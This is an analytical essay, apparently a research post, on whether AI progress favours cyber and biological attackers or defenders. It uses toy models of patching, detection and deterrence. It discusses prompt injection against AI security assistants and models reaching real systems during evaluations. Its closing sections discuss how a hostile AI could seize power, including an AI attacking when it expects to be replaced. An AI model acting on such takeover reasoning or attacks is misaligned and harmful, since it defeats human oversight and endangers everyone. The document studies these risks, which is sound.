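Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes similar progress on a separate set of attack tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

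These are strong results about attack, but they come from increasing A while D stays fixed. The attacker's success should rise in such a test whichever way the balance shifts as both sides grow. The table gives three invented success functions. Each side starts with one unit of investment, and then either the attacker alone or both sides grow to nine.

| Attacker's chance of success | At the start | Only the attacker grows | Both sides grow | Type of scaling |
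|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / (A + √D) | 50% | 90% | 75% | Offensive |
| A / (A + D) | 50% | 90% | 50% | None |
| A / (A + D²) | 50% | 90% | 10% | Defensive |

A test in which only the attacker becomes more capable gives 90% in all three rows, so it cannot distinguish them. The result is still a useful warning for a company whose defenses have not changed. The third column describes such a company, and better AI won't help it until it uses that AI.

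Adding an AI defender would let the institute's test measure whether greater capability favors attack or defense. The older model could defend the network against a copy of itself, and then the newer model could do the same. If the attacker succeeded more often in the second contest, the gain in capability would have favored attack. The defender would also have to keep the company's services running, since otherwise it could win by disconnecting everything.

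The test would need a network easier than Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into Zero Energy even without an active defender, so its success rate against one would probably start at zero. The rate could not fall any lower, so the test would not detect a shift toward defense.

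## Do defenders turn equal capability into equal protection?

A success function counts a defender's capability as protection from the moment the defender has it. In practice the defender still has work to do, such as installing a patch, persuading a manager or vaccinating a population. Suppose only a share c of the defender's capability ends up protecting anything. Under the ratio form with m equal to 1, the attacker's chance of winning is then

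A / (A + cD)

The balance shifts only if c changes as both sides grow, because a constant c acts like the fixed weights described earlier. If both sides double their investment from 1 to 2 while c falls from 1 to 0.5, the attacker's chance of success rises from 50% to 67%. Slow repairs, uneven adoption, weaknesses in the defender's own AI and the time physical work takes could each lower c.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

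Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. Suppose instead that the defender fixes only a share q of the flaws it finds, and that each side finds a share f of the program's N flaws. The attacker's expected supply of usable flaws is then

E[S] = N × f × (1 − q × f)

This supply peaks when f is 1/(2q), so it peaks later if the defender fixes a smaller share. If the defender fixes half or less, the supply keeps growing until both sides have found every flaw. The table assumes a program with ten flaws.

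| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Fixes 80% | Fixes 50% | Fixes 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

The last column is close to the early results of one large search, which Anthropic records in a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The final share will probably be much higher, since maintainers need time to respond and may fix a flaw before the fix is recorded. Meanwhile, an attacker with a similar model can look for the same flaws.

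Large companies can repair far more. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand that month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Customers still have to install the fixes without breaking anything. If each of 1,400 fixes had a 0.1% chance of causing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault would be 75%.

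Hurried patching may already have caused some failures. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, among others. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that organizations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and such patching can itself cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this patching. The government and the companies had no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages or that they were connected, and Microsoft said that its own did not stem from AI.

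A defender can reduce the work by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. VulnCheck reports that attackers exploit 1.4% of recorded flaws. If the same share applied to the 4,866 unfixed flaws, 68 repairs would be enough, but the defender would have to know which 68 to make. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* assumes that staff sort flaws less accurately when reports arrive faster than they can assess them, so dangerous flaws wait behind minor ones.

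The same paper simulates an organization with 260 connected systems, in which AI speeds up the discovery of flaws eightfold. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60% left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. This result favors repair, although the paper's abstract emphasizes that isolating systems can work better than faster repair.

### A race with a growing crowd

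How long a flaw stays open also matters, because news of it can spread among attackers. Cosandal and colleagues mention a 2026 campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

In their model, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others at rate λ, then exploits the flaw and leaves at rate θ. The crowd therefore grows at rate λ − θ. Defenders find each flaw at rate δ. They can patch μ flaws per unit of time while γ new ones arrive, which leaves a spare capacity of μ − γ. In these symbols, the condition described earlier for a finite expected number of exploits per flaw is

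λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ

The expected number of exploits per flaw depends on how quickly flaws are fixed and how quickly the number of attackers grows. Suppose the chance that a flaw is still open halves every month while the number of attackers triples. Each month then adds 1.5 times as many expected exploits as the month before, so the expected total grows without limit. Most flaws still get fixed after a few exploits, but the rare flaw that stays open for years attracts so many attackers that it dominates the average.

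The table gives the published example, in which AI doubles the capability of both sides, followed by two variations calculated with the same formula.

| | Crowd growth | Discovery | Spare patching capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Both sides double | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unlimited |
| Both double, and the defender divides its effort better | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.8 |
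| Both double, and attackers also finish twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |

Doubling capability makes the number of attackers grow more than three times as fast, because they recruit twice as quickly but take as long as before to finish and leave. Spare patching capacity rises sixfold, because the number of new flaws stays the same. Flaw discovery only doubles, so it becomes the bottleneck.

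The defender can avoid this outcome without more capability. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of discovery and patching, the best split sets the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity. In the example, this reduces the expected number of exploits to about a ninth of what it was before AI. This assumes that the defender can convert patching capacity into discovery without loss, which may be hard if patching needs engineers and discovery needs computers.

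The result also depends on what AI speeds up. It seems odd that AI would help attackers recruit but not finish. If it does both, the attackers disperse sooner and the doubling helps the defender. The number of exploits also can't be infinite, since the world has a limited number of attackers. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in each flaw, and the expected number of exploits stays finite. The more reliable lesson is that a defender's protection depends on its slowest step. That step is discovery in the example, but Anthropic's ledger suggests it is now repair for many software maintainers.

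### Organizations that don't use the defenses they have

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that the theory of scaling fits only organizations that respond to risk by investing in defense. The largest technology companies do this because they expect skilled attackers and know that a breach could affect millions of users. Most companies are what the paper calls "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. In a UK government survey cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% required proof of identity beyond a password, and 19% had trained any staff in security during the past year.

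Spending little on security can make sense when attackers have better options. Skilled attackers have been scarce, partly because legal software jobs pay well and partly because the police sometimes catch criminals. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 20% chance of earning $5,000, so it is worth $1,000 on average. If the attack takes $3,000 worth of skilled labor, it isn't worth attempting. If AI cuts that cost to $100, the company becomes worth attacking even though its defenses haven't changed.

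Uneven adoption can help attackers even when defenders improve more on average. Suppose every attacker and defender starts with a capability of 1. Attackers then double theirs, half the defenders quadruple theirs, and the other half stay at 1. Defenders now average 2.5 and attackers 2. Under the ratio form with m equal to 1, an attacker has a 33% chance of success against an improved defender and a 67% chance against an unchanged one. An attacker that can choose its targets can pick the unchanged defenders, which raises its chance of success from 50% to 67%.

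The paper predicts that many companies will increase security spending only after an attack. Companies also have less reason to prevent breaches because part of the damage falls on customers whose data leaks. Matching today's best-defended companies would still not be enough, because AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack.

### Why defenders hesitate to automate

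Even organizations that buy AI defenses may not let them act. *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), a post by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker needs to know whether its exploit works, but a defender also needs the people who run and depend on a system to accept a change to it.

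Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarizes the rest of Chismon's argument. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, for example when its malware makes contact from inside the target. Defenders often can't tell whether an action has worked. They also act on the live system they want to protect, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

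This problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose one suspicious event in 1,000 is a real attack, and an AI system classifies 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless events correctly. It will almost always catch the attack, but it will also raise about ten false alarms. If it shuts down the affected system after every alarm, automation does more good than harm only if a mistaken shutdown does less than about a tenth of the damage of a successful attack. An attacker loses very little if its AI is wrong ten times for every success, unless someone notices the failed attempts.

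According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defenders in critical industries need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI security products, an obstacle attackers don't face.

Chismon recommends starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as summarizing reports of new threats for human analysts. The NCSC suggests judging other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. In the example above, disconnecting one laptop for ten minutes might do a thousandth as much harm as a successful attack, so automating it would be worthwhile despite the false alarms, but it might not be worthwhile to automate disconnecting a hospital's whole network.

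### What the attacks of autumn 2026 had in common

The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools search exhaustively, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run. Yet the attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

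This supports the idea that poor uptake limits protection more than a shortage of defensive technology does. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. The evidence is biased, however, because the NCSC can report only attacks that someone noticed. Today's automated tools are noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

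The increase in attacks also seems to have lagged behind the increase in known flaws. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discoveries, according to Martin's report on the warning from Britain's cyber chief. This delay could mean that defenders were patching in time, or that attackers had not yet caught up.

Organizations that wait for an attack before investing may struggle to find help. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms cannot keep up with the rise in attacks, though others disagree about how serious the problem is. Training a human specialist takes years, while an attacker can start another copy of its software in seconds.

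Central services could protect organizations that do little to protect themselves. A software company can install updates automatically, and a cloud provider can secure thousands of customers at once. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* accepts that customers benefit from some of the leading companies' spending this way, but points out that many also run software of their own. Britain plans a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention. Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet made autonomous defense safe enough to rely on.

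### When the defense becomes a target

New capability can also give an attacker something new to attack. In *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions* (2019), Jacquelyn Schneider describes how digital networks make armed forces more effective but leave them with more to lose if an enemy disrupts those networks. When forces depend heavily on highly vulnerable networks, each side has a reason to strike first. New technology can therefore increase the advantage of striking first even if it doesn't change the required ratio.

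Whether such a technology is worth adopting depends on how often the attacker can disable it and how strong the defender is without it. Suppose a network raises an army's strength from 10 to 20, but the army forgets how to fight without it, so its strength drops to 6 when the network fails. Its average strength is higher with the network unless the enemy can disable it more than 71% of the time. If the army keeps its old skills, its strength is 10 when the network fails, so it is never weaker than it was before adopting the network.

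AI defenses carry a similar risk. A security assistant has to read emails, files and records in which attackers may have hidden instructions. Majumdar and Chavan note that the consequences of such an instruction depend on whether the model can use tools. An assistant that can only summarize an email might write a misleading summary, but one that can also change the firewall might let the attacker in. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can also corrupt the information an AI system relies on, or tamper with the system before the defender installs it.

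Some of the exposure comes from testing. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Attackers have also adopted defenders' tools. The NCSC says the automated frameworks used in the autumn's attacks were built for red teaming, in which an organization attacks its own systems to find weaknesses.

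### How a stronger defense can make attacking more rewarding

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a less direct effect. Attackers use AI both to make their attacks more powerful and to find ways around the defender's AI. The second use is worthless if the defender has no AI, and becomes more valuable as the defender adds more. With a constant left out, the chance of a breach is

p × h(A) / (p × h(A) + (1 − p) × (1 + e(A) × D))

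Here p is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI. h(A) represents more powerful attacks and increases with the attacker's investment. e(A) is the effectiveness of each unit of the defender's investment, and it falls as the attacker invests more. Bono calls this lost effectiveness the adversarial discount.

Suppose p is 50%, h(A) is the square root of 1 + A, and e(A) is 1/(1 + A). The table gives the chance of a breach before and after the attacker invests one unit.

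| Defender invests | Attacker invests 0 | Attacker invests 1 | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 58.6% | 8.6 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 48.5% | 15.2 |
| 3 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 16.1 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 22.0% | 12.0 |
| 18 | 5.0% | 12.4% | 7.4 |

A moderate investment by the defender nearly doubles what the attacker gains from its first unit of AI. That gain eventually falls, because a very strong defense is hard to overcome even with AI. Investing in defense invites a larger response from the attacker, but in this example the defender is still safer in each row than in the row above.

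When both sides grow equally, these functions produce the reverse of OD-scaling. The chance of a breach falls from 50% to 49% when each side has one unit, then rises to 61% with eight units each and 83% with 99. The defender's total protection levels off while the attacker's power keeps increasing. This is because each unit of defense loses effectiveness about as fast as the defender adds new ones. If the attacker's power also leveled off, so would the chance of a breach. Bono does not estimate either function from data, so the model shows only how offensive scaling could arise.

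A defender can also use AI to attack its own systems and fix the flaws it finds. Bono expects this to reduce the discount but not remove it, because the defender still has to make a safe change to fix each flaw.

Sharing information works better in the model. Suppose a defender has to watch N attack surfaces, such as email, cloud accounts and laptops, with a fixed capacity to process warnings. Let g be the share of what it learns about an attack on one surface that also helps it on the others. At the start of the contest, the effect of an extra unit of attack relative to an extra unit of defense is proportional to

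N / (1 + g × (N − 1))

With 100 surfaces and no sharing (g = 0), the attacker's relative advantage is 100 times what it would be with one surface. It falls to about nine times if g is 0.1, and if g is 1, the number of surfaces doesn't affect the advantage.

An organization can share warnings among its own systems, but it needs other organizations' data to recognize an attack campaign that targets many organizations. Bono argues that companies will share too little, because each bears the burden of contributing while everyone benefits. They may also spend too much on defenses that only divert attackers to other companies. Even full sharing would not stop an attacker from compromising a trusted supplier, though it could help the supplier's customers detect what the attacker does next.

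### Delays that software cannot remove

A software patch can reach millions of machines in a day, faster than a vaccine can reach millions of people. Biology is therefore a harder test of whether equal gains in AI give equal protection. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. This kind of knowledge can help people develop treatments or misuse pathogens.

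AI can help design a vaccine, but design was already the fastest step for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. The table counts from January 11, when researchers published the virus's genome.

| Step | Finished in 2020 | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | January 13 | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing to test them | March 16 | 63 |
| Early trials, before the large trial began | July 27 | 133 |
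| Large trial and US emergency authorization | December 18 | 144 |

If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, the vaccine would have arrived in 340 days instead of 342. Distribution took even longer. A year after the first authorizations, just over half of the world's people had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

AI might shorten the other steps by predicting which candidates will fail or by helping factories increase production. But immune responses take weeks to develop, and a large trial has to continue until enough participants catch the disease. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that could be too slow without other measures, because an outbreak that started with 100 cases and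 doubled every five days would reach about 100 million in that time.

Attackers face physical delays too. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as major remaining barriers for novices. But an attacker can work through these delays before anyone knows about the threat, while a vaccine developer can start only after identifying the pathogen. Defenders can use that earlier period to prevent attacks. AI developers can stop their models from answering dangerous requests, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders.

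### Protection without knowing the threat

Air filtration avoids much of the vaccine's delay because it does not depend on which pathogen is in the air. Suppose a room's ventilation replaces its air twice an hour, and a filter adds the equivalent of four more replacements an hour. The room then gets three times as much clean air, so the concentration of airborne particles falls to about a third. In a standard model of airborne infection, this would reduce a 30% risk of infection in that room to about 11%.

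Filtering indoor air can be enough to stop an outbreak from growing. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average, and three quarters of infections come from shared indoor air. If filters prevent two thirds of those infections, each person infects one other on average. If only half of the shared air passes through filters, each person infects about 1.5 others, and the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly.

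Filtration also makes saturation more plausible. As Chris Said pointed out, new pathogens could require hundreds of separate vaccines. But pathogens can reach people by only a few routes, such as air, water, food and touch, and a defender that blocks a route doesn't have to anticipate every pathogen that might use it. AI that helps an attacker change a pathogen's biology would not necessarily help the pathogen get through a filter.

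Filters do little against infection at very close range and nothing against diseases that spread by touch. Installing them across a country could take years, so they avoid the delay only if people install them before an outbreak. Buildings whose owners can't or won't pay would remain exposed, like the companies that don't install patches.

### What defenders have that attackers lack

Developers can give defenders new AI models first, as Anthropic did when Mozilla used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to search Firefox for flaws. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers also offer certain products only to organizations they have vetted. How much early access helps depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. After a six-month head start, a defender that finds and fixes 20% of its remaining flaws each month would have 26% of its original flaws left, while one that fixes 5%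 a month would have 74% left. The head start ends when attackers obtain a comparable open model or buy access from an illegal reseller.

Some defenders have a second advantage because they have access to source code. A company can search its own product's source code, while an outsider sees only the finished program, which is much harder to read. Open-source projects don't have this advantage, because anyone can download their code. For other companies, the advantage may shrink over time, because AI can make obscure code easier to understand.

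Defenders' most durable advantage may be control of the system itself. A defender can record all activity on its network, plant decoys, and require extra approval for unusual actions. An intruder has to explore without knowing where these safeguards are, and a careless move can expose the intruder. Defenders use this control when they harden systems and improve threat detection, which AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists among the ways AI can help them.

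A defender can also shrink its attack surface instead of searching all of it. If flaws are spread evenly, a defender that removes half of its software also removes half of the flaws without having to find them, and needs only half as much effort to find the rest. An organization with no AI can do this by turning off services that nobody uses.

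## How large a lead would a superior AI attacker need?

In both of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, the lead an attacker needs depends on how much the defender has already invested. The attacker needs no lead over much of the range of defender investment, but above a certain level of investment, no lead is large enough. The figures below are new calculations from their formulas.

Suppose an attacker wants to get 1 unit past the line on the front with ten points, where the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through and neither side can use more than 1 unit at a point.

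| Defending force | Smallest attacking force that succeeds | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 2.2 |
| More than 4.5 | None | No lead is enough |

Against 4 defending units, an attacker that sends one unit to each point loses 0.8 units and gets 0.2 through at each, so it has to attack five points to get a total of one unit through. Against 4.5 defending units, it gets only 0.1 through at each point and has to attack all ten. It can't use an eleventh unit because it is already attacking every point at full strength.

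An attacker that always has twice the defender's forces succeeds until the defender reaches about 4.4 units, while one with a thousand times the defender's forces succeeds until the defender reaches 4.5. Near the limit, a slightly stronger defense therefore offsets even a very large lead.

The software model has a similar limit, but it comes much later. The next table shows how the required ratio for a program with 1,000 flaws depends on the average number of zero-days the attacker needs.

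| Flaws the defender has found | One zero-day | Ten zero-days | A hundred zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 990 | 0.1 | 1 | No lead is enough |
| 999 | 1 | No lead is enough | No lead is enough |
| 1,000 | No lead is enough | No lead is enough | No lead is enough |

If the defender has found 990 of 1,000 flaws, an attacker that has found only 100 can expect one of them to be a zero-day, so even a far inferior attacker can still get in. When one zero-day is enough, the defender must have found almost every flaw before the size of the attacker's lead matters. An attacker that needs a hundred zero-days can no longer succeed once the defender has found just over 900 flaws, because fewer than a hundred remain.

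The last few flaws may be harder for real defenders to find than this model assumes. In the earlier variant, where a search can find the same flaw twice, the defender needs about 6,200 units of effort to reduce the expected number of missed flaws to two. An attacker can then expect to find one zero-day after about 690 units, a ninth of the defender's effort.

People usually measure a lead in AI in months, but the same number of months can mean very different ratios of capability. If capability doubles every six months, a developer that is six months ahead has a 2:1 lead. If it doubles every month, the lead is 64:1. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that steady exponential growth preserves the ratios between competitors but faster growth widens them. His worst case is a sudden leap, because the first developer to make it could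 use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

An attacker can also wait too long. If a defender with 4 units on the ten-point front doubles its forces every six months, it passes 4.5 units after about one month. An attacker that waits for an overwhelming lead may find that no lead is enough. This risk gives it a reason to strike early.

### Why better can succeed where more cannot

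Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 flaws are blind spots, which only the attacker can find. Even if the defender finds all the others, an attacker that finds everything still has 5 zero-days. To expect one zero-day, the attacker has to find only a fifth of all the flaws, which takes 200 units of effort against the defender's 995. If the defender increases its effort tenfold, the attacker still needs 200 units, so the required ratio of attacker to defender effort falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Blind spots therefore add another offensive phase after the defensive one, because the defender's extra effort finds no more flaws.

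A lead in quantity fails against saturation because the attacker can only send more of the same force against points the defender has already closed. A lead in quality can open a new point or weaken the old defense at every point. For example, once the defender has 5 units on the ten-point front, nothing gets through, however large the attacking force. But if better tactics let the attacker break through with only 1.5 times the defender's local strength instead of twice, it gets 0.25 units through at each point. It can then get a whole unit past the line with a force of 4, which is smaller than the defender's.

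The defender can offset this modest improvement in quality with more troops, since a force of more than 6 units would again keep the attacker from getting a whole unit through. But a large lead in quality can make saturation useless. If the attacker needed only 0.9 times the defender's local strength, it could get 1 unit through even when the defender had filled every point.

An attacker with a great deal of spare computing power can use some of it to look for new kinds of attack. The conclusion that no lead is enough therefore holds only while the attacker is limited to the methods that the model includes.

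An attacker may not need new methods if the defense is far from saturated. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could have the advantage if they outnumbered people, controlled more resources and coordinated against humanity. This lead in quantity would be most dangerous while many targets still had gaps that enough ordinary attackers could find.

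Defenders can sometimes contain an attack that exploits a blind spot. Suppose a power company has 20 separate systems, and an attacker knows of five blind spots that each open a different system. The company can disconnect those five systems and try to keep the other 15 running. But if all 20 share an operating system, a single blind spot in it could open them all.

Detection helps when attacks come one after another. If defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each use of a blind spot, and close it everywhere once they notice, the attacker can use it ten times on average. Five blind spots would give it about 50 break-ins, far too few to take over thousands of networks one at a time. An attacker that expects this may save its blind spots and use them against every target at once. Defenders would then have to rely on existing preparations, such as backups that an intruder can't reach and equipment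 that people can run by hand.

### From one break-in to domination

A successful attack can do terrible damage without giving the attacker a decisive strategic advantage. To dominate all its rivals, an attacker has to defeat many targets, keep control of them, and survive whatever the others do in response.

Attackers often have the advantage of needing only one way in, but an attacker trying to rule the world must defeat every serious rival. Suppose 50 countries have independent defenses and an attacker has a 95% chance of defeating each one. Its chance of defeating all 50 is less than 8%. To have a 90% chance of defeating them all, it would need a 99.8% chance against each.

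These odds no longer hold if the defenses fail together. If all 50 countries rely on the same AI model, an attacker with a 95% chance of disabling it has about a 95% chance of defeating them all. A surviving country also has to be strong enough to keep resisting the attacker. People who hold out in bunkers delay extinction, but they may not prevent domination.

To keep control, an AI attacker must be able to do more than break into systems. It runs on chips and electricity, so if it destroys the society that supplies them before it can replace the workers, it also destroys itself. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, takes this into account. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) quotes the passage in which an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering open land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, it releases a dozen biological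 weapons in major cities and uses drones to kill the few survivors. Consensus-1 already controls much of the world's industry by then, so the attack completes its domination, and the more important contest took place earlier, when people let it gain that control.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies to Buterin by distinguishing between preventing a sudden total victory and winning the war. For example, better network security might keep an AI from shutting down France's power grid, but France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the two largest economies, the United States and China.

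Retaliation is hard to prevent by force alone. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each of a country's 300 nuclear warheads before launch. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 5% chance of disabling them all. An attack on the network that carries launch orders might be more promising, since it could stop every warhead at once.

A country that can retaliate also has to know whom to strike and what the attacker would hate to lose. An AI might have copies in data centers worldwide, including some in the country it attacks. It might also deceive early-warning systems so that two countries retaliate against each other.

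Buterin argues that defenders could deter an AI that already has a powerful position without being sure of defeating it. A high chance that its attack would fail even partly could be enough. Suppose the AI values its present position at 80, total victory at 100 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of victory is above 80%. But if it expects people to replace it soon, and so values its present position at only 5, any chance above 5% is enough. Deterrence therefore depends on what the AI expects to happen if it doesn't attack, as well as on the strength of the defense.

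### Would other developers be close behind?

Defenders are better off if the AI protecting them is nearly as good as the attacker's. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a leading developer can stay ahead even as its capabilities spread. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such progress lets smaller developers reproduce old capabilities, but it also lets the biggest spenders build better models.

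Followers can catch up if performance has a ceiling, beyond which more computing power adds little. For example, programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little to gain. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader at such a ceiling can still run more copies of its model, or faster ones. This is a lead in quantity, which saturation can defeat. They suggest that leaders could use this lead for defense, but that its success may depend on whether the capability favors attack or defense.

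A small lead can still matter a great deal. Pilz and colleagues expect the leader to gain outsized benefits in contests where a side gains only by doing better than its opponent, such as high-speed trading. Such contests resemble the ratio form with a high exponent m. If m is 20, a side with a 10% lead wins 87% of the time.

A defense may be far from saturation even when its performance is near a ceiling. Reading 99% of digits correctly may be good enough, but a defender that finds 99% of 1,000 flaws still misses ten. An attacker that has also found 99% of the flaws can expect to have 9.9 of those ten as zero-days, and one that has found every flaw has all ten. At this level, the number of zero-days depends on how many flaws the defender has missed, and the attacker's lead makes almost no difference.

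Buterin's main complaint about AI 2027 is that it gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even aging by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival could foil any particular plan of attack if it prepared carefully. But he doesn't expect such a rival to exist, because he pictures the leading AI companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, so that nearly all the new technology comes from AIs with the same hidden goals. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome, and he would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then,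 at least one of them would need AI that its developers could trust, and he expects the extra work of building it to set a company back more than three months.

Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, because both a takeover and broad physical defenses would take years to build. How much the delay matters depends on how fast production grows. Suppose a takeover requires three years of building robots, and a rival starts six months after the leader. If both sides build robots at the same constant rate, the leader will have built for 36 months and the rival for 30, so the leader's advantage is only 1.2:1. If each side's stock of robots doubles every two months, the leader's advantage is 8:1.

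### Does defense have to work everywhere?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "We'd Lose". The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, describes attempts to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as dicey. The book also tells a story of how such an AI might win. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the AI releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers. People then turn to the AI for cures, as it predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one possible scenario, and their case does not depend on its details.

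In that story, the attacker gains more power because the victims need protection. Even a perfect air filter would help only if someone other than the attacker had seen a reason to install it.

A more general argument for pessimism is that defenders have to succeed in every field. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) calls this the "many-to-one" problem. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict that suggest the necessity* adds that the attacker chooses the field. If defense were easier than attack in a war between microscopic machines, a hostile superintelligence would attack in some other way. Evidence that defenders are gaining in software would then be a poor guide to whether they could survive.

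Suppose an attacker might find a decisive weapon in any of ten fields, and defenders have a 90% chance of being safe in each. If these chances are independent, defenders have only a 35% chance of being safe in all ten. But only weapons that could bring about domination belong in this calculation, and there may be far fewer of these than there are ways to do harm. Buterin concedes that the biological defenses he describes would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones. He argues, however, that such drones couldn't produce the sudden and complete victory in AI 2027, and that it is easier to see how defenders could use similar technology against them.

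Buterin sets three conditions for these defenses to work. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must not be able to hack everyone's defenses and disable them all at once. And it must not control information enough to persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. These conditions depend on each other, since a city that runs its own police gains little if it buys their software from the same company as every other city.

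Buterin expects defenders to eventually have a large advantage over hackers, because developers with good enough AI could find all the bugs in a program before releasing it. He makes exceptions for software whose purpose is hard to specify and for code that isn't critical to security, but not for the systems that keep people alive. The AI 2027 scenario includes 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin says that if even they couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

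This is a good argument that secure code is possible in a world with superintelligence. It doesn't show that hospitals and power companies would have that code before an attack, or that the AI copies able to write it would be working for them. Even an AI that knew how to secure a power grid would need the grid operators' permission to do it.

Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defenses in time. Replying to Kokotajlo's post, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He also noted that after the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had not stopped laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defenses. These examples are evidence about how societies prepare, but not about whether a well-prepared society could defend itself.

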